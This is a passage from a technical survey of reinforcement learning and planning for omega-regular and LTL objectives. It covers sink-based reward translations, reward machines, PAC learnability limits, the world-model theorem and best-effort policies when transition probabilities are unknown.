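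The second counterexample has just one pair and no red transitions. It works because the reward depends on how often green transitions occur, whereas the goal only requires that they never stop. One policy always produces a green transition every ten steps, so it succeeds with probability 1 and earns 0.1 per step. With probability 1/2, another policy produces a green transition at every step, and otherwise it produces none. It succeeds with probability 1/2 but earns 0.5 per step on average.

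### Turning the goal into a state to reach

Hahn and colleagues avoided both problems with a different automaton and a different reward. A *limit-deterministic* Büchi automaton may have several transitions for the same letter at first, but is deterministic from its first accepting transition on. One example is the two-state automaton for "from some point on, stay in A forever". Its only choice is when to switch from "unsettled" to "settled".

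In the product, the agent makes this switch itself, as an extra action. No choice of when to switch can make a failing history count as a success, because the automaton accepts only histories that meet the goal. With an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton, the agent might need to know future states to choose correctly, but here it can wait until it reaches an end component in which it can succeed, and then switch. Every omega-regular goal has a limit-deterministic automaton for which some memoryless policy on the product attains the original value.

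The construction then adds a new state, the *sink*. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$ and continues as before with probability $\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is now to reach the sink. If accepting transitions keep occurring forever, the agent reaches it with probability 1, since it avoids the sink on the first $n$ of them with probability $\zeta^n$, which goes to 0 as $n$ grows. But an agent that makes only $k$ accepting transitions, and so fails the original goal, still reaches the sink with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is at most $k(1-\zeta)$.

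Moving $\zeta$ towards 1 makes these false successes rare. For a memoryless policy, let $a$ be the probability of achieving the original goal, and let $f$ be the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent enters the set of states that it will keep visiting forever. The probability $p(\zeta)$ of reaching the sink then satisfies

$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the best success probability exceeds the next best by some gap $d$. Once $(1-\zeta)f$ is below $d$ for all of these policies, any of them that maximises the chance of reaching the sink is also optimal for the goal. If some policy achieves the goal with probability 1, every $\zeta$ works, because a policy reaches the sink with probability 1 only if it achieves the goal with probability 1.

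In practice $\zeta$ may have to be large even then. In one experiment, the agent's first action leads into one of two chains of states. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout, but there are none after it ends. The second has none until its end, where they continue forever. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta = 1/2$, it leads to the sink with probability $1 - 2^{-20}$, within one millionth of 1. For small $\zeta$, Q-learning rated the two chains equally, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As $\zeta$ approached 1, the success rate jumped to 1. However, an agent with $\zeta = 0.9999$ makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink, so it rarely gets the signal it learns from.

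The learned values also don't identify a good policy by themselves. If a state has an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop, taking either one has value 1, because the agent can always take the accepting loop later. Waiting in place caused the same problem in the linear program for known probabilities. Hahn and colleagues' software picks at random among the actions with the highest value, so it takes the accepting loop infinitely often with probability 1. They tested it on 21 small problems, the largest with 122 states, and confirmed the learned values with a program that was given the probabilities.

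### Why Rabin automata don't work

In 2020 the same group found a translation for parity automata, but nobody had found one for Rabin automata. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, no translation works for all Rabin automata.

The result concerns *memoryless translations* of deterministic automata, in which rewards may depend only on the automaton's current transition and on parameters such as $\zeta$, whose values may depend on the MDP. In every finite MDP, some choice of parameters must make the scores rank policies by success probability, up to an arbitrarily small error. The rule that turns an infinite sequence of rewards into a score must also be *convex*. That is, if two memoryless policies have the highest score, so does a policy that randomises between them at every step. Discounted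 sums and long-run averages are both convex.

Suppose a robot can move freely between rooms A and B, and its goal is to eventually stay in A forever or stay in B forever. A two-state Rabin automaton that tracks only the current room recognises this goal. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both optimal. If the scores are convex, a robot that chooses between the rooms by tossing a coin at every step must also get the highest score. But this robot fails with probability 1, because it keeps visiting both rooms.

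In general, a memoryless translation with a convex score requires two conditions. If the agent succeeds by visiting every state of one set infinitely often, and also succeeds with another set, then it must succeed with their union whenever the automaton allows it, and the same must hold for failure. In 1993 McNaughton connected these conditions with the existence of memoryless optimal policies for both players in a game. Parity automata always meet them, so the theorem does not rule out translations that add memory. A parity automaton for the goal with the two rooms needs only one extra state, but converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton can multiply the number of states by a factorial.

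### Reward machines and learning in the limit

With the sink, the right value of $\zeta$ still depends on $f$ and $d$, and therefore on probabilities the learner doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le et al., 2024) gives a translation to average reward that has no such parameter. It uses a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads the agent's states and actions and outputs a reward at every step.

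Average reward can't express every omega-regular goal without such memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, a car that never visits the station can earn the same average as one that makes a single detour to it, because a finite detour doesn't affect a long-run average. A reward machine with three states (no visits, one visit, and more than one) solves this by giving a reward of 1 only while the count is one.

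The general construction is easier to follow if the learner knows the support of the MDP. It can then compute the end components of the product in which the agent can succeed. Inside such a component, Le and colleagues choose a smaller one that has exactly one action per state, such as "always move". The machine outputs 1 at each step as long as the agent takes the prescribed actions, and 0 forever once it deviates. If the machine instead rewarded every step in the larger component, a robot whose goal is to visit room B infinitely often could get the full reward by staying in room A forever, since both rooms belong to that component.

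When the support is unknown, the machine records every transition that has occurred and prescribes actions as if no other transitions existed. If the agent deviates, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition. There are only finitely many transitions, so the record eventually stops changing. If the agent takes the prescribed actions from then on, then with probability 1 the record already contains every transition those actions can produce, so the agent is in a component where it succeeds.

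A policy's average reward therefore cannot exceed its success probability. For every policy, there is also another whose average reward is at least the first policy's success probability, because an agent can switch to the prescribed actions once it reaches a suitable component. So every policy that is optimal for the average reward is also optimal for the goal, and the same holds for ε-optimal policies.

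The machine is finite but can be enormous. With two rooms, two actions and a one-state automaton, there are $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 8$ conceivable transitions, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible records. With ten rooms instead of two, there are 200 conceivable transitions and $2^{200}$ possible records.

Le and colleagues maximise the average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. In round $k$ they use the discount factor $1 - 1/k$, aim for a policy within $1/k$ of the best, and allow a failure probability of $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. When the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, a successful round always returns a policy that is also optimal for the average reward. Therefore, every policy the algorithm returns from some round on is optimal, although the algorithm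 can't detect when it has reached that round. This is called *learning in the limit*, and it is possible for every omega-regular goal in every finite MDP.

### Learning from a single run

Many of these methods train in episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one. A robot already in service may have only one uninterrupted run to learn from. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a model-free method for this case. The paper mainly covers *communicating* MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

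Their method covers *absolute liveness* goals. A satisfiable LTL goal $\varphi$ belongs to this class if it is equivalent to $\mathrm{F}\,\varphi$, which means that adding any finite prefix to a successful history leaves it successful. "Visit B infinitely often" and "from some point on, stay in A" qualify, but "never enter B" does not. In a communicating MDP, the value of such a goal is either 0 or 1, because the agent can always return to a state where success is possible and try again.

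Model-free algorithms for average reward usually need a communicating environment, but the product of the MDP and the automaton may not be communicating even if the MDP is. For example, if the agent switches the automaton for "from some point on, stay in A" to "settled" too early and then leaves A, the automaton can never accept. Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that keep the product communicating. Absolute liveness helps because, if the automaton restarts partway through a run and accepts the rest, the whole run satisfies the objective.

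In their experiments, a version of Q-learning for average rewards reliably found optimal policies without resets, even on problems where earlier methods failed because the product wasn't communicating. Its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods even when they could use resets. The approach can also maximise a second, numerical reward among the policies that are best for the goal.

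### A number of samples known in advance

A *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is stronger than learning in the limit. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the learner must return an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL goal has such a guarantee exactly when it is a bounded-horizon goal. For all other LTL goals, no such guarantee is possible, even with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state.

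This example is adapted from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025). A robot must choose between two doors and can't come back. The left door leads with equal probability to a room where a lamp is always on or to one where it is always off. The right door leads to a room where the lamp comes on at each step with probability $\beta$. The goal is to see the lamp on infinitely often. If $\beta = 0$, the robot should go left, and it succeeds with probability 1/2. If $\beta$ is positive, however small, it should go right, and it succeeds with probability 1. The optimal policy needs no memory in either case.

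A learner that has never seen the lamp on the right come on can't tell whether $\beta$ is zero or just very small. If $\beta = 10^{-9}$, the probability of seeing the lamp come on in a million samples is only about 0.001. For any number of samples fixed in advance, some positive $\beta$ is so small that the learner will almost certainly see exactly what it would see if $\beta$ were 0, and so return the same policy. If that policy goes left with probability $x$, it falls short of the optimal value by $(1-x)/2$ when $\beta = 0$ and by $x/2$ when $\beta > 0$. The larger of these shortfalls is at least 1/4.

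The same rooms cause the same difficulty for open and closed goals, but not for a goal with a deadline:

| Goal | Left door | Right door, $\beta = 0$ | Right door, $\beta > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the lamp on infinitely often | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| See the lamp on at least once | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Never see the lamp on | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| See the lamp on within ten steps | 1/2 | 0 | at most $10\beta$ |

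In the first three rows, the success probability behind the right door jumps as soon as $\beta$ is positive. In the last row, it changes only slightly when $\beta$ is tiny, so a learner that overlooks such a $\beta$ loses almost nothing.

Knowing the support wouldn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the room on the right has two exits instead of a lamp, and at each step the robot leaves through the good one with probability $\beta$ and through the bad one with probability $\beta'$. It succeeds with probability $\beta/(\beta+\beta')$, which can be anything between 0 and 1. Even if the learner knows that both probabilities are positive, it learns almost nothing about their ratio until it sees the robot leave, which rarely happens.

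### Why discounted reward is different

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, show that any objective that assigns a score to every infinite history is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*. This means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two histories that agree for the first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

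The proof cuts each history off after $H$ steps and scores it using one arbitrary continuation, which changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$. Known PAC algorithms can solve the resulting finite-horizon problem, whose states are finite histories. A policy that is nearly optimal for this problem is also nearly optimal for the original one.

Discounted reward is uniformly continuous. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first $H$ steps add at most

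$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

to the score. With $\gamma = 0.99$, any two histories that agree for 917 steps have scores within 0.01 of each other. With $\gamma = 0.999$, this takes about 11,500 steps.

A yes-or-no goal gives every history a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. Such a goal is therefore uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps always determine its score, which makes it a bounded-horizon goal. Average reward isn't continuous, because no finite beginning of a history affects it.

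A learning program also needs a way to find which $H$ to use. Yang and colleagues consider *computable* objectives, for which a program can read a history and calculate its score to any accuracy. Such a program reads only finitely many steps before it outputs an approximation, so the rest of the history can't change the score by much. With finitely many states and actions, a single limit on the number of steps works for all histories, and a program can compute that limit. Every computable objective is therefore uniformly continuous, and a program can learn it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Yang and colleagues also give a PAC-learnable objective that doesn't meet them.

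Reward machines with discounted rewards meet the condition. So do some rewards designed to approximate LTL goals, once their parameters are fixed. For example, Alper Bozkurt and colleagues proposed in 2020 to discount later rewards by one factor at accepting states of the automaton and by another at all other states. Yang and colleagues write that their proof also applies to the sink construction of 2018, but this can be true only if the learner also discounts future rewards. Without discounting, two histories can match for any number of steps with no accepting transition, after which one never takes an accepting transition and the other reaches the sink with probability 1.

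A PAC guarantee for such an approximation doesn't apply to the goal itself. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a lamp with $\beta = 10^{-9}$ is worth almost nothing, so the learner goes left, although the right door would let it achieve the goal with certainty. Finding the best policy for the goal would require a discount factor much closer to 1, and there is no way to tell how close without knowing $\beta$.

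### Adding a parameter of the environment

A learner can have a PAC guarantee for more goals if it knows something about the environment beyond its size. Wagner and colleagues study the goal of visiting a target infinitely often and use two such quantities. The first, $p$, is the smallest positive probability of any transition within a maximal end component, counting only actions that can't lead out of it. The second, $B$, is the longest expected time that an agent following a deterministic memoryless policy can take to enter a set of states that it then keeps visiting forever.

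Given a lower bound on $p$ and an upper bound on $B$, about

$$\frac1p + \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples of each action in each state are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learner uses the samples to identify the end components, merges each into a single state, and then solves a reachability problem. An earlier algorithm by Cameron Voloshin and colleagues needed about $n^2B/\varepsilon^4$ samples for the second part, where $n$ is the number of states. For ten states and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 40,000 times as many, if one ignores constants and logarithms.

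Wagner and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than their bound, so the term $1/p$ is unavoidable. In the lamp example, the robot settles within two steps whatever $\beta$ is, so a bound on $B$ does not constrain $\beta$, and the learner has to know that $\beta$ is either 0 or at least $p$. If the robot only needs to see the lamp on once, a bound on $B$ is enough, because the time to settle then includes the wait for the lamp, which averages $1/\beta$ steps.

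The same work covers agents that must also visit a second target infinitely often with at least a given probability. This can make memory necessary even for simple tasks. Suppose a robot in a safe room can leave whenever it likes, and leaving takes it to a treasure or a pit with equal probability. It must maximise its chance of getting the treasure while avoiding the pit with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with probability 0.2. A memoryless robot can't do this, because if it has any positive probability of leaving at each step, it eventually leaves with probability 1. The robot has to toss a biased coin once and remember the result. In general, the agent can achieve the optimum by choosing at random, at the start, between two deterministic policies that each need only one bit of memory.

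If no bounds are available, the learner can guess them. After $N$ samples, it can assume that $B$ is at most $N^{1/4}$ and aim for an error of $N^{-1/4}$. This bound eventually holds, and with probability 1 the success probability converges to the value, though this is again a guarantee only in the limit.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, replace numerical bounds with an assumption about the MDP's structure. Their algorithm uses Q-learning without a discount factor to learn to reach a target. It converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if no end component contains a state where the outcome is still undecided. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the discount factor to shrink errors with every update. Chang and Bansal show that the proof can use the expected time until the run ends instead. Their algorithm stores one estimate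 for each state and action, rather than one for each possible transition, and on standard benchmarks it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best method that estimates transition probabilities.

A small example shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose a robot can wait or make a single attempt that succeeds with probability 1/2. All estimates start at 0, and the first update to each replaces it entirely. If the first attempt succeeds, the value of trying becomes 1. The next time the robot waits, the value of waiting also becomes 1, because the robot could still try afterwards. More attempts bring the value of trying down towards 1/2, but the value of waiting stays at 1 because the robot can wait again afterwards, so the learned policy is to wait forever.

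Chang and Bansal note that merging each end component into a single state turns any MDP into one that meets their assumption. But a learner can do this only if it knows the end components, and the lamp example shows that no fixed number of samples is always enough to find them.

### The goals of the world-model theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that one can work out the transition probabilities of an agent's environment from its choices alone, if the agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of goals. Each goal is built from sub-goals, which require the state and action to be in a given set now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent must complete a sequence of sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*. A composite goal is a finite list of sequences, and the agent succeeds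 if it completes at least one.

All these goals are open, because an agent that completes a sequence does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. They are also omega-regular. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines an "eventually" sub-goal as met at the first opportunity, and if the agent then misses a "next" sub-goal, the whole sequence fails. For example, a robot that must eventually reach the kitchen and then start the dishwasher at the next step fails if it doesn't start the dishwasher one step after first reaching the kitchen. A deterministic automaton therefore only has to remember which sub-goal comes next, and for a composite goal, finitely many such automata can run side by side.

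This works only if the list is finite. The goal "at some moment, have spent equally many steps in each room" can also be written as a list of sequences of "now" and "next" sub-goals, with one sequence for each way of reaching equality. But that list is infinite, and no finite automaton recognises the goal.

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, communicating and fully observed, with probabilities that don't change over time. By the theorem for omega-regular goals, each of their goals has a deterministic optimal policy with finite memory. They define an optimal agent as one that attains the highest possible success probability for every goal. This result guarantees that such an agent exists, though one might not exist for open goals in general. Since there are only finitely many different goals of a given depth, a single finite machine that receives the goal as an input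 could be optimal for all of them.

An agent may still be unable to learn to achieve these goals within a known number of samples. Suppose a robot must be in room X the first time it enters either X or Y. One action takes it to X or Y with equal probability. Another takes it to a waiting room, from which it moves to X with probability $\beta$ and to Y with probability $\beta'$ at each step. The best action depends on which of $\beta$ and $\beta'$ is larger, and both may be arbitrarily small. This is true even if the robot can return to the start from X and Y, which makes the environment communicating.

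The goals in the proof take much less memory to achieve than to recognise. Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the door between two rooms opens. The agent has to try the door $n$ times, and its first action is a bet that the door will open either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. An automaton has to count the attempts and the successes to tell whether the agent won. Two memory states are enough for the agent, because it only has to place the bet and then keep going back to try the door.

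An optimal agent bets on the more likely outcome, so the value of $k$ at which it changes its bet is close to the median number of successes, and this reveals the probability. The estimate is less precise for an agent that isn't optimal. If the true probability is $P$ and the agent's success probability is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal of depth up to $n$, the error is at most

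$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

This error bound is about 0.014 for a door that opens with probability 0.9 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth up to 1,001. Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to partially observed environments.

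## 2022 to 2026: planning when the probabilities are unknown

Learning from experience takes trial runs, and it works best if the probabilities stay the same from one run to the next. A robot that enters a building for the first time may know that a door can open or jam without knowing how likely either is, and the chance of jamming may change as the hinges rust. In 2023, Aminof and colleagues asked what an agent should do if it knows only which outcomes are possible (the support of its environment) and their probabilities can depend on everything that has happened so far.

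The environments have finitely many states and actions. Two environments are *similar* if they have the same starting state and the same possible transitions after every finite history, so they differ only in the probabilities. The agent knows that it is in one of a set of similar environments, but not which one. Its policies are deterministic.

### When the odds depend on the past

In an environment of this kind, there may be no optimal policy even if the agent knows every probability and only has to reach a target. The agent that could wait before tossing a single biased coin had no optimal policy, because waiting another step always improved its odds.

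The cause might seem to be that the probability of tails gets arbitrarily close to 0. But Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Beyond strong-cyclic*, published in 2022, describe an environment with the same difficulty in which no possible outcome ever has a probability below 1/3. After $n$ steps of waiting, an attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+3},$$

which gives 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and so on. These numbers rise towards 1/2 without reaching it, so the value is 1/2 and no policy attains it.

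If an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, each possible environment may have a different optimal policy. In an example from the same paper, a casino offers an agent money that it can use only to place one of two bets. Either bet might win, but the agent doesn't know which is more likely to. No choice is optimal in every environment, but the agent should clearly accept the money and bet, because it can't win otherwise.

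### Policies that no other policy beats everywhere

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as likely to succeed in every environment in the set. It *strictly* dominates the other if it is also more likely to succeed in at least one of them. A policy is best-effort if no policy strictly dominates it. In the casino, placing either bet strictly dominates refusing the money. Neither bet dominates the other, so both are best-effort.

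Applying this definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many policies in infinitely many environments. Aminof and colleagues found a test that distinguishes only three cases. After a given finite history, a policy is *winning* in an environment if it succeeds from there with probability 1, *losing* if it succeeds with probability 0, and *pending* otherwise. If the set contains all environments with a given support, a policy is best-effort exactly when it meets two conditions after every finite history that it can produce:

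- If some policy is winning from there in every environment, this one is too.
- If some policy has a positive chance of success from there in at least one environment, this one does too.

The conditions on a best-effort policy apply after every history. An agent that could not guarantee success with probability 1 at the start may reach a state from which it can, and from then on its policy must do so.

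Suppose a robot wants to leave a room. It can try the door as often as it likes, or it can jump out of the window once, which either works or destroys it. Trying the door forever looks better, but the door's chance of opening might be 1/3 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/27 on the third and so on. The robot then gets out with probability at most

$$\tfrac13 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{27} + \cdots = \tfrac12.$$

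So no policy wins in every environment, and jumping at once is best-effort too.

A designer may be willing to rule out probabilities that shrink toward 0 like this. An environment is *bounded* if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that every possible transition always has probability at least $\varepsilon$. In a bounded environment, the door stays shut for $m$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so a robot that keeps trying gets out with probability 1. If the set contains only bounded environments, trying the door wins in all of them and jumping is no longer best-effort. The robot doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$, which can differ between environments.

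Best-effort policies also exist in planning without probabilities. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) explains that in this setting, a best-effort policy guarantees the goal after every history from which a guarantee is possible. After other histories, it keeps success possible if the environment cooperates. In both settings, if some policy is certain to win from the start, the best-effort policies are exactly the winning ones.

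### The Lebesgue Density Theorem

The proof of the characterisation uses the *Lebesgue Density Theorem*, which in the plane describes what fraction of a disc a shape covers as the disc shrinks around a point. If the point is well inside the shape, the shape eventually fills the disc, and if it is well outside, the shape eventually covers none of it. At a point on a straight edge the shape covers half of each small disc, and at a right-angled corner it covers a quarter. The theorem states that the fraction tends to 1 at almost every point of the shape and to 0 at almost every point outside it. The exceptions, such as points on edges and corners, have total area zero, however ragged the shape is.

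The theorem applies to infinite histories with cones in place of discs and probability in place of area. Under a fixed policy in a fixed environment, it implies that for almost every successful history, the probability of success given the first $n$ steps tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Lévy's zero–one law gives the same result.

Aminof and colleagues include a short proof. Let $S$ be the set of successful histories along which the probability of success keeps falling below 0.9, and suppose that $S$ has a positive probability $s$. Some collection of cones covers $S$ and has total probability below $s/0.9$, because one can cover any Borel set with cones whose total probability is as close as desired to its own. Each history in $S$ later enters a smaller cone, inside one of these, where success has probability below 0.9. Any two cones are either disjoint or nested, so one can keep only the largest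 of the smaller cones and get a disjoint collection that still covers $S$. Since $S$ takes up less than 0.9 of each,

$$s \;<\; 0.9 \times \frac{s}{0.9} \;=\; s,$$

which is a contradiction. The same argument works for every number below 1 in place of 0.9.

It follows that if a policy has any chance of success, there is some finite history after which it is almost certain to succeed. An unknown environment might make that history very likely.

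### Why dominance is rare

Suppose policies $\sigma$ and $\tau$ act identically up to some finite history $h$ and then choose different actions. If $\sigma$ dominates $\tau$, then from $h$ either $\sigma$ wins with probability 1 in every environment, or $\tau$ fails with probability 1 in every environment.

To see why, suppose neither is true. Then $\sigma$ has a chance of failing from $h$ in one environment, and $\tau$ has a chance of succeeding from $h$ in a possibly different one. Since the policies take different actions after $h$, a single environment can behave like the first after $\sigma$'s action and like the second after $\tau$'s. Say $\sigma$ succeeds from $h$ with probability 0.9 in this combined environment, and $\tau$ with probability 0.01.

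By the density theorem, $\tau$ can produce some longer history $h'$ after which it succeeds with probability above 0.975. Now change the environment so that each step of $h'$ is very likely, and an agent that takes the actions in $h'$ produces the whole of $h'$ with probability at least 0.975. Then $\tau$ succeeds with probability at least $0.975^2$, or about 0.95. The other policy, $\sigma$, leaves this path at $h$. The change doesn't affect what happens after its action there, so it still succeeds from $h$ with probability 0.9. Even if it always succeeded when the history missed $h$, its total would be at most

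$$0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925.$$

So $\tau$ does better than $\sigma$ in this environment, and $\sigma$ doesn't dominate it.

A policy is best-effort exactly when it meets both conditions after every history. If it fails one of them after some history $h$, another policy does better from $h$, and switching to that policy at $h$ gives a policy that strictly dominates the original. If it meets both after every history, no switch can give a policy that strictly dominates it.

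### A best-effort policy for every Borel goal

Aminof and colleagues use the test to prove that a best-effort policy exists for every Borel goal, the same class of goals that Martin's determinacy theorem covers. They start from an arbitrary policy and go through all finite histories, shorter ones first. At each history $h$ that the construction hasn't already settled, they do one of the following:

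1. If the current policy isn't winning from $h$ in every environment but some other policy is, they switch to that policy from $h$ on.
2. Otherwise, if the current policy is losing from $h$ in every environment but some other policy isn't, they switch to that one from $h$ on.
3. Otherwise, they change nothing.

If the resulting policy is winning from $h$ in every environment, or losing from $h$ in every environment, they also fix its actions after all later histories that begin with $h$. Each history has only finitely many others before it in the list, so the action after it eventually stops changing, and the final policy takes that action.

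However, a limit of good policies can be bad, as when the policies "wait $n$ steps, then toss" converge to "wait forever". The construction avoids this because it never replaces a policy that has a chance of winning unless the new one is certain to win. For example, if an agent is due to toss after five steps, the construction never makes it wait for a sixth just to improve the odds.

If the current policy has a positive chance of success from $h$ in some environment once the construction has processed $h$, the final policy still has a positive chance from $h$. A later change of the second type doesn't reduce this chance, because it affects only histories after which the policy had no chance in any environment. A later change of the first type, at a history that the policy can reach from $h$, switches to a policy that is certain to win from there, and the construction then fixes that policy's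 actions. If some policy is winning from $h$ in every environment, the final policy is too, because the construction adopts such a policy and then doesn't change it.

The argument assumes only that the goal has a probability under every policy. It doesn't give an algorithm, because it goes through infinitely many histories and requires knowing, at each one, what every other policy could do. It also doesn't limit the memory a policy needs. For the goal "move at exactly the square-numbered steps", some policy wins in every environment, so every best-effort policy must also win in every environment, which requires an unbounded counter.

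Best-effort policies can exist where optimal ones don't because the standard is lower. The robot that must return from room B as fast as it got there has no optimal policy when it knows the probabilities. If it knows only the support, setting out at once and waiting a thousand steps first are both best-effort. The criterion rules out waiting forever, but it doesn't rank the long wait above setting out at once, because the door might jam more often later.

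### Which sets of environments the theorem covers

The proof requires the set of environments to be closed under two operations. *Amplification* makes a chosen finite history as likely as desired, short of certainty, without affecting the probabilities elsewhere. A *shift* combines two environments so that one applies after a chosen history and action and the other everywhere else. Any set of similar environments closed under both operations has a best-effort policy for every Borel goal. The set of all environments with a given support meets these conditions, as does the set of all bounded ones.

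Amplification fails for some natural sets of environments. If every positive probability must be at least 0.01, a history of 100 steps with two possible outcomes each has probability at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Amplification also fails for the set of all MDPs with a given support. In an MDP the door jams with the same probability $p$ every time, so the history "A, move, A, move, B", where the door jams once and then opens, has probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that knows its environment is an MDP but not which one.

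Some condition of this kind is necessary. If the set contains only one environment, a best-effort policy is simply an optimal policy, and the waiting agent has no optimal policy.

### Two random walks

Aminof and colleagues give an example where the best first action depends on the unknown probabilities. The agent's first action, $a$ or $b$, starts one of two random walks, and its later actions have no effect. At each step, the walk started by $a$ goes left with probability $p$, and the walk started by $b$ goes left with probability $1-p$. The agent achieves its goal if, at some moment, the chosen walk has taken more steps left than right. Like the goal for a single walk, this goal is open but not omega-regular.

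The formula for a single walk gives the success probabilities:

| Environment | First action $a$ | First action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 3/4$ | 1 | 1/3 |
| $p = 1/4$ | 1/3 | 1 |

The two environments have the same support. In each, one action is certain to work and the other isn't, but the actions swap places.

The 2022 paper used a stricter definition of best-effort policies. In every environment and after every history, the policy had to be winning if any policy is winning in that environment, and at least pending if any policy is pending. For this goal, such a policy would have to start with $a$ when $p = 3/4$ and with $b$ when $p = 1/4$. No policy does both, so none meets the stricter definition.

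Under the 2023 definition, both actions are best-effort, because neither is certain to work in every environment but each has a positive chance of working in all of them. The policies "always $a$" and "always $b$" are therefore memoryless best-effort policies for this goal, even though no finite automaton recognises it.

### Finite memory for LTL goals

For LTL goals, the exact probabilities do not affect which policies are winning if the environments are bounded and have *Markovian support*, meaning that the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. The probabilities of those states may still depend on the whole past.

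When the agent uses a finite-memory policy, the combined states of the environment, the policy and the goal's parity automaton form a finite graph. Because the environment is bounded, with probability 1 the history eventually enters a part of the graph that it can't leave, and then takes every transition in that part infinitely often. The policy is winning if the largest number is even in every such part it can reach, losing if it is odd in all of them, and pending otherwise. Which of these it is depends only on the graph, and so only on the support. In the random walks the corresponding graph is infinite, and whether success has probability 1 depends on $p$.

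Aminof and colleagues turn this into a simple algorithm. It gives all possible outcomes of each action equal probability and computes a finite-memory optimal policy for the resulting ordinary MDP. After every history it can produce, an optimal policy has the best of the three verdicts that any policy could have there, since otherwise switching policies there would raise its success probability. The verdicts are the same in all the other bounded environments, so the policy is best-effort in the whole set. For these goals, a policy that meets the stricter of the 2022 and 2023 definitions always meets the other.

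A *strong-cyclic* policy works by trial and error, such as "push the door until it opens". Planners already knew that such a policy succeeds with probability 1 in an MDP. The 2022 result extends this to every bounded environment with the same support, even if the probabilities drift.

A designer who gets the probabilities wrong but the support right still ends up with a best-effort policy. This guarantee may be weak, because when there is no second attempt, an action that succeeds with probability 0.7 and one that succeeds with probability 0.1 are both best-effort.

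The transfer between environments can fail for infinite-memory policies, even for simple goals. Suppose the agent must press a button and can do so after any step of a random walk that moves left with probability $p$. A policy that counts steps and presses the button only when the walk first gets ahead to the left succeeds with probability 1 if $p \ge 1/2$, but not if $p < 1/2$. The environments must also be bounded. In the earlier example of the robot at the door, pushing forever wins if the door's chance of opening stays above some positive number, but not if it shrinks fast enough.

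In 2023, Aminof and colleagues showed that the support may also depend on the past, as long as a finite machine can track which transitions are possible, as with a door that locks for good after its third use. They also proved that finding a finite-memory best-effort policy is complete for doubly exponential time, so its worst-case complexity is no higher than that of finding an optimal policy with known probabilities.

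The proof that it is no easier starts from an arbitrary yes-or-no problem solvable in doubly exponential time, because a best-effort policy always exists and asking whether there is one would be trivial. By the theorem of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, each instance of the problem translates into an MDP and an LTL goal that some policy achieves with probability 1 exactly when the answer is yes. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the problem gives a second MDP and goal, achievable with probability 1 exactly when the answer is no. The proof then combines the two MDPs so that the agent's first action decides which one it enters. Exactly one of them allows success with probability 1, so a best-effort policy has to enter that one, and its first action gives the answer.

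### Ranges of probabilities

Designers often know more than which outcomes have nonzero probability. In a robust MDP, the fully observed counterpart of a robust POMDP, they know a range for each probability and usually plan for the worst case.

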